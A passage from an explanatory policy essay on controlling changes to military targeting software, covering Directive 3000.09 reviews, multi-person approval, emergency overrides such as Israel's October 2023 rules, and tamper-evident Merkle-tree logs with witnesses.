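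### What the department must test again

The directive requires further testing of any changes made after a weapon's first operational tests, to make sure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers should use automated tools such as simulations where they can, and look for new operating states, which are conditions the system could not enter before. The department must also monitor whether a change in the weapon's surroundings calls for more testing, even if its software stays the same.

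This would catch a software update that stopped an operator from aborting an attack. It might not catch the fuel truck change, because recommending more trucks doesn't damage any safety feature in the ordinary engineering sense. The retest would cover legal answers only if the program office defined correct answers to a set of test cases as critical features.

The amount of retesting is also partly discretionary. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, explains that any change to a system's operating state, for example through machine learning, would require new testing. The directive leaves much of this testing to the discretion of the department's operational test office. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut that office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous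 Weapons Rules* (2026). The office would probably order fewer tests after such a cut, regardless of what the directive allowed.

Before a weapon enters service, the officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. This requirement is sensible, but engineers could use the same ability to loosen a rule just as quickly.

### The update ordered in June 2026

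On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Department of Defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid use of AI, while requiring rigorous testing. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that the short deadline raised "serious questions" about whether the department had analyzed the risks. Gallego (2026) was particularly concerned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths.

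The review had produced no public outcome by late July, when Just Security still described the update as pending. The deadline fell on September 3, so a program office should check for a later edition before relying on the 2023 text.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the directive's existing review process into law, the Arms Control Association reported. The bill would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons. A statute would make it harder for the department to drop the review, although its value would still depend on what counts as a substantial change.

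The president's memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the federal government's knowledge and approval. But it doesn't require anyone outside the Department of Defense to approve the department's own changes.

Outsiders also know little about how the senior review works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that in October 2023 the department would not discuss the review of any particular weapon.

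### Collecting several signatures

Under the military handbook, a proposed major change goes to a configuration control board, whose members usually come from fields such as engineering, logistics, training and contracting. The members advise, but the chair alone decides, and the chair is often the program manager, whose job is to deliver the program on time. For a change to a legal rule, the board should include lawyers, and approval should require the consent of several people.

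NIST describes a control called dual authorization, in which a system accepts a change only if two qualified people approve it. It recommends rotating this duty to make collusion harder. Engineers can use digital signatures to extend the idea to any *k* of *n* approvers, such as three of five. Each approver has a secret key, which their computer uses to sign a hash, a short code calculated from the new software. Altering a single character of the software would change the hash. The targeting system checks the signatures against a stored list of approvers and installs the software only if three different approvers have validly signed.

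Another method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits one key among the approvers. In the simplest version, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each approver knows one other point on the line. Any two approvers can draw the line and find the key, but one alone learns nothing about it, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Using a parabola instead of a line requires three approvers. With Shamir's method, somebody has to reassemble the key and could then copy it. Newer threshold signature schemes avoid this by combining partial signatures, so the whole key never exists in one place.

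Separate signatures are probably better for legal rules, because an investigator would want to know who approved a change, and some threshold schemes produce a single signature that does not reveal this. With either method, engineers must protect the list of approvers and the number of approvals required at least as well as the rule itself. Otherwise an administrator could reduce "three of five" to "one of five" and install the change alone.

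The US military has long used a two-person rule for nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with one, and each of the two people present must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a missile launch center, two officers must turn keys or switches placed too far apart for one person to operate alone. These measures work well against a lone saboteur or a single mistake.

Only the president can order a nuclear attack. The officers who receive the order check that it is authentic, not whether launching is the right decision. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. A signature system for targeting software could fail in the same way. It would stop an engineer from secretly adding fuel trucks as targets, but requiring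 more signatures wouldn't help if the approvers only confirm that the defense secretary wants the change.

The second person also has to understand both the legal opinion and the rule's formula. A lawyer who can't read the formula and an engineer who can't judge the opinion can each check only half of the change. In the fuel truck case, neither would necessarily have noticed that the formula tested where a truck was loaded.

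### Five approvers and one superior

Suppose five people review a bad change, and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly consenting. If they judge independently and the system requires three approvals, the chance that the change passes is the sum of three cases:

- Exactly three consent: 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 5.12%
- Exactly four consent: 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.64%
- All five consent: 0.2⁵ = 0.03%

The total risk is about 5.8 percent, much lower than the 20 percent risk with a single approver. But suppose one superior also has a 10 percent chance of swaying all five. The change is then certain to pass in that 10 percent of cases and has a 5.8 percent chance of passing in the rest, so the overall risk is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.058, or 15.2 percent.

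The last column below assumes that each approver is reachable 90 percent of the time.

| Approvals required | Bad change passes if approvers are independent | Bad change passes if a superior may sway all | Enough approvers are reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver alone | 20% | 28% | 90% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 15.2% | 99.1% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 10.6% | 91.9% |
| All five | 0.03% | 10.0% | 59.0% |

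Requiring all five people to approve a change almost eliminates independent mistakes but still leaves a risk of about 10 percent, because the superior can sway everyone. It also prevents changes, including urgent corrections, about 41 percent of the time.

Adding approvers reduces the risk surprisingly little, and less than making them more independent of their superior. If the system required five of nine approvers, the risk would be 11.8 percent. Keeping five approvers and halving the chance that the superior sways them would reduce it to 10.5 percent.

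Choosing approvers whom no single person can control helps even more. If the superior can sway only three of the five approvers and the system requires four approvals, the superior still needs one of the other two, and the risk falls to 4.2 percent. As a rule, the number of required approvals should exceed the number of approvers under any one official.

The senior review in Directive 3000.09 does not meet this standard because its three approvers, who must all agree, work under the defense secretary. With the same assumed figures, a bad change would pass 0.8 percent of the time if the approvers were independent and 10.7 percent if the secretary might sway them. These percentages are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how often such officials wrongly approve a change.

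A flawed legal opinion can mislead approvers as thoroughly as a superior can. If all five rely on it, they may sincerely agree and still be wrong. At least one approver should therefore get legal advice from someone who did not help write the opinion. Approvers also need time to read what they sign, and the number of changes may grow. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reported that new department guidance on developing software with AI took effect on September 8. If AI helps engineers propose several times as many changes, the same five people may start approving them out of habit.

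### Who can replace an approver

An official who can't persuade an approver may be able to remove that person. In February 2025, Hegseth fired the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and Air Force, saying he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and did not obstruct the president's orders. He also argued that officers in these posts had traditionally chosen one another, and that this insulated group had preserved a status quo that wasn't working.

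The second reason has some merit, because approvers who choose their own successors may share blind spots and so be less independent of one another than they look. Elected leaders also need some way to replace officers who refuse lawful orders. But when one person replaces several lawyers at once, the resulting group can depend on that person. In the calculation, the firings could raise the 10 percent chance that a superior sways everyone, even if each new lawyer is competent and honest.

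The two fired officers did not approve software changes, so their removal only suggests how such a system could fail. Designers could reduce the danger without taking away the power to dismiss anyone. For instance, a new approver's key could be inactive for its first 30 days, and the system could block any loosening of the rules if more than one approver had changed in the past three months. The secretary could still install a new team, but the new team could not immediately approve a change that the old one had rejected. Ordinary retirements would also cause delays, so the department would need trained deputies whose keys were already active.

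Finding someone outside the secretary's control is harder. Congress can't give one of its members a vote on each change, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress may not keep a veto over individual executive decisions. The department's inspector general has some independence by law, but President Trump fired the person in that post in January 2025. The best available choice may be a mix of people with different bosses and careers, such as a judge advocate from a service that did not ask for the change, a tester, and a lawyer from another department, though all of them would still be under the president.

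### Installing the change and undoing it

The approvers should sign the exact software that the testers examined, along with the test results and the legal opinion. If they sign only a description, an engineer could install a slightly different version by mistake or on purpose. The person who wrote the software should not install it.

The department could then run the new rule in the background for a week or two. The program would record the new rule's recommendations but keep showing officers those from the old rule. If the tests predicted about 200 extra trucks and the new rule selects 900, something about the road differs from the test cases. After that, one unit could use the new rule before the others receive it.

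Engineers should keep the old version ready to restore and practice restoring it. The request should also define what triggers a return to the old rule, such as an attack on a hospital delivery or the withdrawal of the General Counsel's opinion. One duty officer could have the authority to restore the old fuel truck rule, since a mistaken return would mainly let the enemy sell fuel for a few more days. A mistaken return could be much more dangerous for a rule that protects US troops or a town from attack, so a second person should confirm it.

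Restoring the earlier version of the software doesn't withdraw the recommendations already made under the new rule. Trucks that the new rule selected may be on a list for the next morning's strikes, with copies in other programs or on paper. Each recommendation should therefore carry the version number of the rule that produced it, so that staff can find those trucks and remove them from every copy of the list before the aircraft take off.

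## Suspending a rule in an emergency

Reviewing, testing and installing a change to targeting software can take weeks, but a commander may have only minutes. The quicker options are a waiver, which is official permission to skip a required review, and an override, which temporarily suspends a rule in a running system without rewriting it. Before building either, designers have to know which rules can lawfully be suspended in an emergency.

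### What necessity can excuse

The law of armed conflict already allows for military necessity. The 1907 Hague Regulations forbid destroying enemy property unless the necessities of war "imperatively" demand it, and the duty to take precautions covers only feasible ones. An officer whose troops are under fire can therefore do less checking than one planning a strike for next week and still comply with the same rule.

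Some German lawyers before the First World War argued that extreme necessity released an army from the laws of war altogether. American tribunals at Nuremberg rejected this argument. In the Hostages case (1948), the judges wrote that military necessity and expediency "do not justify a violation of positive rules", even if obeying them means losing the war. The same judges acquitted General Lothar Rendulic on a charge of laying waste to northern Norway, because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. The rule on property has an exception for necessity, which the rule against killing prisoners lacks, and the judges applied that exception to the facts as he saw them.

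Lawyers still dispute some cases, including reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state commits to make its enemy stop breaking the law. The Geneva Conventions ban reprisals against prisoners and the wounded, and Additional Protocol I extends the ban to all civilians. But Britain reserved a limited right to retaliate when it joined the protocol, and the United States never joined it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake.

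In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer made a moral argument for an exception in a "supreme emergency", when a danger is both imminent and horrifying. He thought a government may then have to kill innocent people to save its community. His example was Britain's bombing of German cities while it faced Nazi Germany almost alone. By his own test, the later raids, including the bombing of Dresden in 1945, were unjustified. Even if Walzer is right, a head of government should make that decision, not a duty officer who can override the rule.

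An emergency may justify suspending a policy limit or a review step, but not the law itself. Engineers and lawyers should mark each encoded rule as law or policy in advance, because nobody will sort them well in an emergency, and the legal rules should have no emergency override. Classifying rules this way is difficult. A requirement that a general approve any strike expected to kill more than five civilians is policy, and a government may drop it. But the general's review may also be the only point at which someone asks whether the deaths would be excessive, which is a legal question.

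### Four ways to suspend a safeguard

| | Who may trigger it | How long it lasts | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waiver under Directive 3000.09** | The deputy secretary of defense, if one of four senior officials asks | No stated limit | The directive requires none, but a statute requires notice to Congress |
| **Naval "battle short" switch** | The crew, normally with the commanding officer's permission | Until someone switches it off | Whatever the crew writes in the log |
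| **Emergency access to hospital records** | In many systems, any clinician with an account | Often one patient's file for a few hours | Name, time and stated reason |
| **Override in Arkin's design** | Two people with separate keys | The attack in question | A log entry for later review |

Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the officials who conduct the senior review are also the ones who may ask the deputy secretary to waive it. The directive does not define the "urgent military need" that justifies a waiver. Other parts of the directive would still require the military to test the weapon and conduct a legal review, but the senior officials would no longer have to verify that lawyers had completed the legal review in coordination with the General Counsel.

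Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) lists the waiver among the directive's "significant loopholes". Nobody outside the government knows how often officials have used it. A spokesperson told reporters in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that this could mean either that no weapon had qualified for it or that officials had waived it for those that did. The U.S. Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the secretary to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days.

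Battle short is a much simpler device. Some shipboard computers shut themselves down when they overheat, and some of these also have a warning horn. According to *Battle Short Mode of Operation*, a Navy training text, the battle short switch bypasses the shutdown and keeps the power on. It is normally used only in battle. Risking the computer makes sense then, since a ship that loses its computer in combat may sink. The crew who flip the switch are on the ship and will suffer if the computer burns out. An officer who overrides a targeting rule, however, mostly puts other people at risk, so the officer's willingness to accept the risk is much weaker evidence that it is worth taking.

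US health privacy rules require hospitals to have a way to access electronic records in an emergency. In many systems, a doctor who lacks permission can open a patient's file by giving a reason, a step known as "breaking the glass". This protects unconscious patients, who can't consent, but hospitals must rely on later checks to catch snooping. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied the access logs of a Norwegian hospital system in 2006 and found that staff used this step far too often for it to count as an exception. The logs were so large, and the stated reasons so uninformative, that nobody could realistically have searched them for misuse.

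Operators can override Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, the program that blocks a robot's unlawful attacks. An operator can always stop an attack that the governor allowed. Arkin wanted a blocked attack to go ahead only if the robot explained which rule it would break and two people authorized it and accepted responsibility.

Permission to suspend a rule looks like permission to break the law, since many of Arkin's rules come directly from the law. The best defense is that the program may be wrong about the facts. If it blocks an attack because it has misidentified a warehouse as a hospital, an officer with better information should be able to correct it. But the software should treat correcting a fact differently from suspending a rule. When an officer says "this is not a hospital," someone can check that claim against photographs, and the ban on attacking hospitals still applies to every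 other building.

### Israel's order of October 7, 2023

Kingsley's *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, describes how quickly the Israeli military loosened its limits on risk to civilians. On the morning of October 7, Hamas-led gunmen attacked southern Israel, killing up to 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. At 1 p.m. that day, the military's leaders authorized mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the target was a low-ranking fighter at home with relatives. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt, and they could sometimes risk five civilian deaths but only rarely ten or more.

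The military's procedures already had four levels of risk, which allowed zero, five, ten or 20 civilian deaths, and the highest became the standard. In software, making the highest level the standard would mean changing a single setting.

A second order, issued at 10:50 p.m. on October 8, let strikes endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. At the full allowance of 20 civilians per strike, the military would have reached that cap after 25 strikes. Officials described the cap as a precaution, though the law professor Michael Schmitt warned that officers might read it as a quota. The military removed the cap two days later.

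The order of October 7 lasted 29 days in its original form. On November 5, commanders began requiring special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. By late January 2024, officers needed special permission for nearly all strikes that endangered more than ten civilians, unless the target was one of the most senior Hamas commanders. But officers could still approve most strikes that endangered ten or fewer. The rules were still much looser than before the war when the Times published its investigation in December 2024.

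The Israeli military acknowledged the change. A senior officer said its leaders had believed that Israel faced an existential threat and had also feared an invasion from Lebanon. In its statement to the Times, the military called the conflict "unprecedented", cited Hamas's tunnels and practice of hiding among civilians, and said these factors affected its own ability to take feasible precautions. It maintained that its methods had consistently followed the law. The military was arguing that the emergency changed what the law required, not that it suspended the law, so the Nuremberg judgments do not settle the question.

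The argument is stronger for warnings and surveillance than for the allowance of 20 deaths. It is hard to defend the same allowance as proportionate for both a rocket factory and a lookout. Officers were still supposed to judge each strike within the limit. It is unclear how often they did, because the military was attacking many more targets than before and had used up much of its list of vetted targets within days.

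A limit on expected deaths also depends on how those deaths are estimated. Officers often assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its neighborhood, which they judged from mobile phone use. On November 16, 2023, a strike hit a house in Gaza City where, according to two survivors, 52 people were sheltering. At least 42 of them died. The military said the strike was aimed at a tunnel. The neighborhood was largely empty, so officers using this method would have estimated that only a handful of people were inside, and a limit of five expected deaths might still have allowed the strike.

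The targets came partly from software. The magazine +972 had reported in April 2024 that a system called Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers were allowed to risk 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Its sources said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving it. The military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and not a list of people to attack. Three officers later told the Times that some units had treated being listed in Lavender as enough to confirm that someone was a militant. The military denied that this was its policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

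More than 15,000 Palestinians died in the first two months of the war, according to Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate civilians from fighters. Nobody can say how many of them would have lived under the old limit, because the military also used heavier bombs, gave fewer warnings and did less surveillance. The main danger in designing an override is that each loosening might look tolerable to the person approving it, while together they expose far more people to harm than anyone estimated.

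### Building an override

Suppose a program recommends rocket launchers as targets only if it has an image less than an hour old. Fighters start shelling a town, clouds hide the launchers from drones, and the duty officer wants to suspend the image rule and rely on radar.

The override should suspend that one rule only for launchers in the area the rockets are coming from. The Israeli order covered every Hamas and Islamic Jihad fighter in Gaza, including many who were not firing at anyone. The drawback of a narrow scope is that the officer will have to ask again if the fighters drive into the next valley.

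The suspension should also end automatically, perhaps after six hours. The Times does not mention an expiry date for the Israeli order, and later orders narrowed it without returning to the prewar limits. A suspension could expire at a terrible moment, such as halfway through a barrage, so the program should give an hour's warning and allow a renewal. As with other temporary changes, a different person should approve the renewal. After three renewals, the officer is in effect asking to change the rule and should have to use the ordinary procedure.

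Requiring two people to trigger the override would stop one frightened or reckless officer from doing it alone. If each person is reachable 90 percent of the time, two named officers will both be available only 81 percent of the time. Allowing any two of four officers to trigger it raises that to 99.6 percent. For a unit that has lost contact with everyone else, designers could let one officer trigger a much shorter override, perhaps 15 minutes, but officers who dislike the two-person rule may then fake a loss of contact to avoid it.

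The program should immediately notify a lawyer and the next headquarters, and put a visible warning on every screen that shows recommendations made under the override. The horn on the Navy's computers serves a similar purpose. Sending notice can be dangerous if an enemy is tracking radio signals, so a unit might have to delay it. But the program should store the message and send it as soon as it can, and the officer should not be able to cancel it.

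Someone outside the unit should then review each override within a few days, including what the unit attacked and who died. These reviews take analysts away from other work during a war, and an officer who expects one may hesitate when speed matters. But without a count of the dead, reviewers can't tell whether the override was a mistake. The Israeli military rarely tried to count civilian deaths after its strikes, according to 11 officers who helped choose targets, so its officers had almost no way of learning how accurate their estimates were.

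### When delay costs lives

The strongest case for loose overrides comes from attacks that leave no time to ask for approval. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force, who said the task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" against a fast-moving threat. A drone can reach a base within seconds of being spotted, and a system that waits for two signatures would get people killed.

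But planners can foresee that emergency and write a rule for it beforehand, as Directive 3000.09 does. Autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks don't need the senior review, as long as an operator supervises them and they target only equipment, not people, so no one has to request a waiver while a drone is approaching. An override should be for emergencies that nobody foresaw, which are rarer.

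The harm from delay also varies widely between cases. In the rocket launcher example, suppose that waiting 30 minutes for an image reduces the chance of hitting the wrong vehicle from 10 percent to 2 percent. If a mistake would kill eight civilians, the image saves 0.64 lives on average. If the crew fires every ten minutes and each rocket kills 0.2 people on average, the wait leads to 0.6 deaths, so the two almost balance. If the crew fires every five minutes, the wait leads to 1.2 deaths, and the officer should skip the image. If the target is instead a low-ranking fighter asleep at home, waiting does almost no harm unless he gets away. These figures are invented, and an officer under fire would not have them, but the comparison is some reason to tie overrides to an attack in progress.

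Skipping checks can also endanger the forces that skip them. Gallego warned in his letter to Hegseth that an adversary might trick hastily fielded weapons into killing a host country's civilians, so that the country would close its bases or airspace to US forces. Michael Horowitz, who led the directive's update in 2022, is less worried. He told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have good reason to avoid weapons that might hit their own troops, but this incentive gives less protection to civilians far from any US soldier.

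### How exceptions become routine

Officers tend to use an override more often once it has worked. The first to trigger it has to explain why, but later officers can cite the earlier uses. The strict rule then starts to look like the exception, particularly to people who arrived after the emergency began.

The Department of Defense has set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The board's list of "blockers" includes testing and certification. Hegseth said that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Some of these barriers are probably pointless, and removing them could do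 a lot of good, but a board that meets every month to grant waivers is not responding to emergencies. The department also wants the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, so a testing requirement that takes longer could come before the board repeatedly.

It is unclear whether the board could waive parts of Directive 3000.09, which is department policy, not a statute. The directive gives the deputy secretary the power to waive them, but the board's staff can take complaints about delay to the same official. The Senate committee's draft bill would write the senior review into law, so the board could not waive it.

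The government does limit some exceptions. The president's June 2026 memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policy. According to *Speed over Caution*, a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), officials can waive this requirement for no more than a year and must report the waiver to the White House. The 2023 directive sets no such limit for skipping the review of an autonomous weapon.

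Frequent overrides may also mean that the rule is wrong. If officers suspend the one-hour image rule every time clouds come in, an hour may be too short for that region, and making the override harder to use would only penalize them for a badly chosen limit. The program should count how often officers suspend each rule. Once the count passes a set figure, such as five in a month, someone should have to propose a permanent change or explain why the rule should stay. The figure should also reflect how many overrides the reviewers can read. If they can examine 20 a week and officers trigger 400, the other 380 will get as little scrutiny as the entries in the Norwegian hospital's log.

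## Keeping a record that shows tampering

A count of overrides is reliable only if nobody can delete any of them unnoticed. An official who expects an investigation may also want to back-date an approval or rewrite an old rule. A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent such changes, but it lets other people detect them. Ordinary records often depend on trusting whoever keeps them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, points out that this trust fails when the record keeper is a party to the dispute. The Department of Defense would nearly always be a party to a dispute over a military system's rules.

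### From a hash to a tree

Tamper-evident logs use hashes, the same short codes that approvers sign when they authorize new software. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash from a file of any size, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

The simplest tamper-evident log is a chain, where each entry includes the hash of the one before it. *NovaFabric* (2026), another design for logging AI agents, traces the idea to work by Haber and Stornetta on time-stamping documents. If someone alters the fifth entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the sixth. Correcting the sixth entry breaks the match with the seventh, and so on to the end. But someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every later hash, so a chain is useful only if an outsider has kept a copy of a recent hash. Chains are also slow to check, because linking an old entry to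 the latest hash means recalculating every hash in between.

A Merkle tree makes checking much faster. The log's owner hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, called the root, remains. The owner signs the root, along with the date and the number of entries.

A made-up two-digit hash makes the tree easy to work out by hand. An entry's hash is the last two digits of the entry times 37. Two hashes are combined by tripling the left one, adding the right one and keeping the last two digits. Suppose four entries record a targeting program's identification threshold, as a percentage, after each of four changes. An engineer once ran the program at 80 without approval, and someone later rewrites the second entry to hide this.

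| | Original log | Altered log |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 91, 85, 93, 88 | 91, 80, 93, 88 |
| Hash of each entry | 67, 45, 41, 56 | 67, 60, 41, 56 |
| Hash of each pair | 46, 79 | 61, 79 |
| Root | 17 | 62 |

Anyone who kept the old root, 17, can tell that the log has changed. A forger could easily avoid detection in the toy version, since an entry of 185 has the same hash as 85, but nobody knows how to find such a match with SHA-256.

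An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log without revealing the others. To prove that 85 is in the log, the owner supplies 67 and 79. An auditor hashes 85 to get 45, combines it with 67 to get 46, and combines that with 79 to get 17, which matches the root. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. For 1,048,576 entries, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

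A consistency proof shows that the owner has only added entries since an earlier date. When the log held just the first two entries, its root was 46. An auditor who kept that number needs only 79 from the owner to calculate 17, which confirms that the first two entries haven't changed. *RFC 9162*, the specification for logs of website certificates by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives the method for logs of any size. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

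### Why the owner needs witnesses

The owner of a log can still keep two versions of it. The Department of Defense could show its inspector general a log that includes a controversial change and show a congressional committee one that omits it. Each version would pass every consistency proof, and nobody would notice unless the two offices compared roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave the remedy to other work.

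The usual remedy is to have independent witnesses sign each new root. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a witness signs only after checking that the new root is consistent with the last one it signed. Auditors reject any root that too few witnesses have signed. Witnesses don't examine the entries, so they could witness a secret log without reading classified text.

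The number of signatures a root needs affects how easily the owner can get two different histories signed. If there are five witnesses and a root needs two signatures, the owner could get two for each history even if every witness was honest. If a root needs three, at least one witness must sign both histories, and that witness would have to be dishonest or careless. If it needs four, at least three witnesses must sign both.

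Witnesses must also be independent of one another. Transparency.dev describes 15 witness devices run by custodians, but a single team operated the network and put its reputation behind it. *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* raises the possibility of a government forcing the witnesses in its own country to comply, which would be a serious problem for a log meant to restrain that government. If the owner signs two conflicting roots, however, anyone who has both can publish them as proof of misconduct.

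### What certificate logs have caught

Web browsers already depend on logs of this kind. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate issued by a company, called a certificate authority, that vouches that the server belongs to the bank. In 2011 an intruder took over DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 fake certificates, according to SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures*. Someone used one of them, for google.com, to intercept the traffic of Iranian citizens.

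The attack led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record certificates as authorities issue them. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed timestamps from at least two logs, as Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains. Website owners can use the logs to find bad certificates issued for their sites, but the logs don't stop anyone from issuing them.

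On September 14, 2015, a brand of the security company Symantec issued a preliminary certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google discovered it through the logs (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec then disclosed 23 test certificates issued without the domain owners' knowledge, and Google's engineers found more in the logs within minutes (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). After a second audit, Symantec reported another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. In 2017 a researcher found over 100 more issued without proper checks, and the investigation that followed led all the major platforms to stop trusting Symantec's certificates.

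This is good evidence that outsiders with a log can find what an organization misses, or leaves out, when it investigates itself. But the browser makers could also punish Symantec by rejecting its certificates. Reviewers of a military log would need comparable power, such as being able to stop a system from using an unlogged rule.

A more recent case went less well. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for an internet address that Cloudflare uses for a public service. Fina said it had issued them by mistake during internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, when outsiders pointed them out, as Zhang (2025) did in *Incident Report*. Cloudflare's system for alerting customers to such certificates did not cover this kind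 of address. Cloudflare had also left alerts off for some of its own domains because there were too many to review.

Cloudflare called the discovery lucky, because most programs that look up internet addresses don't require certificates to be logged. Google (2026) is testing a new kind of certificate in Chrome that an authority can't issue without entering it in a public tree. Military software could work the same way, with a targeting system refusing any update that lacks an inclusion proof or enough witness signatures. The proof travels with the update, so a unit without a network connection could still check it. The system should check the inclusion proof instead of accepting a signed timestamp, which is only a promise that the entry will appear in the log. Valsorda notes that newer logs require this check.

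### Logs for AI systems and attacks

Several 2026 designs apply these methods to AI agents. *Right to History* (2026) records an agent's actions on a computer in a Merkle tree, and *NovaFabric* adds witnesses. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes signed receipts for an AI system's policy decisions but includes no witnesses, so it calls the result only "a local evidence mechanism". That may be enough for a company checking its own software, but it would not be enough for a department whose lawyers and commanders may later disagree with Congress about what they approved.

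The closest proposal for military use is an older one. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes a way to verify that a human ordered each attack by a remotely operated weapon. A state would keep its own full record of the attack, including what the operator saw and which commands the operator gave. A "glass box", named for its public design, would store only the time and a hash of that record. An international body would collect the hashes. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) suggests that this body could request the full record some months later, when the information no longer mattered to the fighting, and check it against the hash.

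The same record could include the hash of the rule the system was using. An investigator could look for that hash in the log of approved changes. A missing hash would mean that someone had fired a weapon under an unlogged rule. Altmann acknowledges that engineers still have to develop and test the scheme, and that researchers need to study how a state might cheat.

### What each entry should hold

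The fuel truck change described earlier might have an entry like this:

| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Old and new rule | Both formulas in full, and whether the change loosens the rule |
| Software | The hash of the exact version the testers examined |
| Legal opinion | The General Counsel's opinion, its date and the hash of its text |
| Approvers | Their names and signatures, and whom each one works for |
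| Dissents | Each objection in full, with the written answer |
| Test results | The 196 newly recommended trucks, including eight bound for hospitals |
| Expiry | The date the change lapses and the version that replaces it |

If OLC or the General Counsel withdraws an opinion, staff can search for its hash to find every rule that relied on it. Dissents should go into the log before approvals, so that the order of entries shows the approvers could have read them. The log should also include rejected proposals. Otherwise, a command could keep resubmitting a change until it found more agreeable approvers.

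The record also needs an entry for every override, waiver and return to an old version, and for each person or system that receives a legal opinion. Entries for recipients would have given the government a ready answer when the judge in the boat-strike case ordered it to list the memo's readers. Staff should correct mistakes by adding a new entry, because editing an old one would look like tampering.

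The log can hold just the hash of each entry, while the full text stays in a classified archive. This keeps the log small and lets many people keep copies, but someone could still destroy the archive. In 2005 the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations. A hash would show that a missing record had existed but could not restore it, so at least one outside office should also hold the text.

### Publishing a hash of a secret rule

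If a government publishes the hash of a secret rule now, it can prove years later what the rule said. Cryptographers call this a commitment. *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) compares it to a locked box with a message inside. Nobody can read or change the message, but whoever has the key can open the box in front of others to reveal it.

A plain hash doesn't protect text that an enemy can guess. If the text is "identification threshold: 0.85" and an enemy suspects the wording, it can hash that phrase with every value from 0.01 to 0.99 and see which one matches. The government should therefore add a salt, a long random number, to the text before hashing it. A random 32-byte salt makes guessing infeasible. When the government releases the text, it also releases the salt so that anyone can repeat the calculation. It has to keep the salt safe until then, because nobody can check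 the text without it.

If OLC had published a salted hash of its boat-strike memo on September 5, 2025, the public could eventually check whether the released version was the one OLC had signed. The hash would also prove that the text existed by that date, though it could have been written earlier.

Redaction complicates this because a memo with blacked-out lines has a different hash from the full memo. OLC could instead hash each paragraph with its own salt and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree. It could then release some paragraphs with their salts and only the hashes of the rest. Readers of the al-Awlaki memo, for example, could have confirmed that the visible pages were genuine while the first eleven stayed secret.

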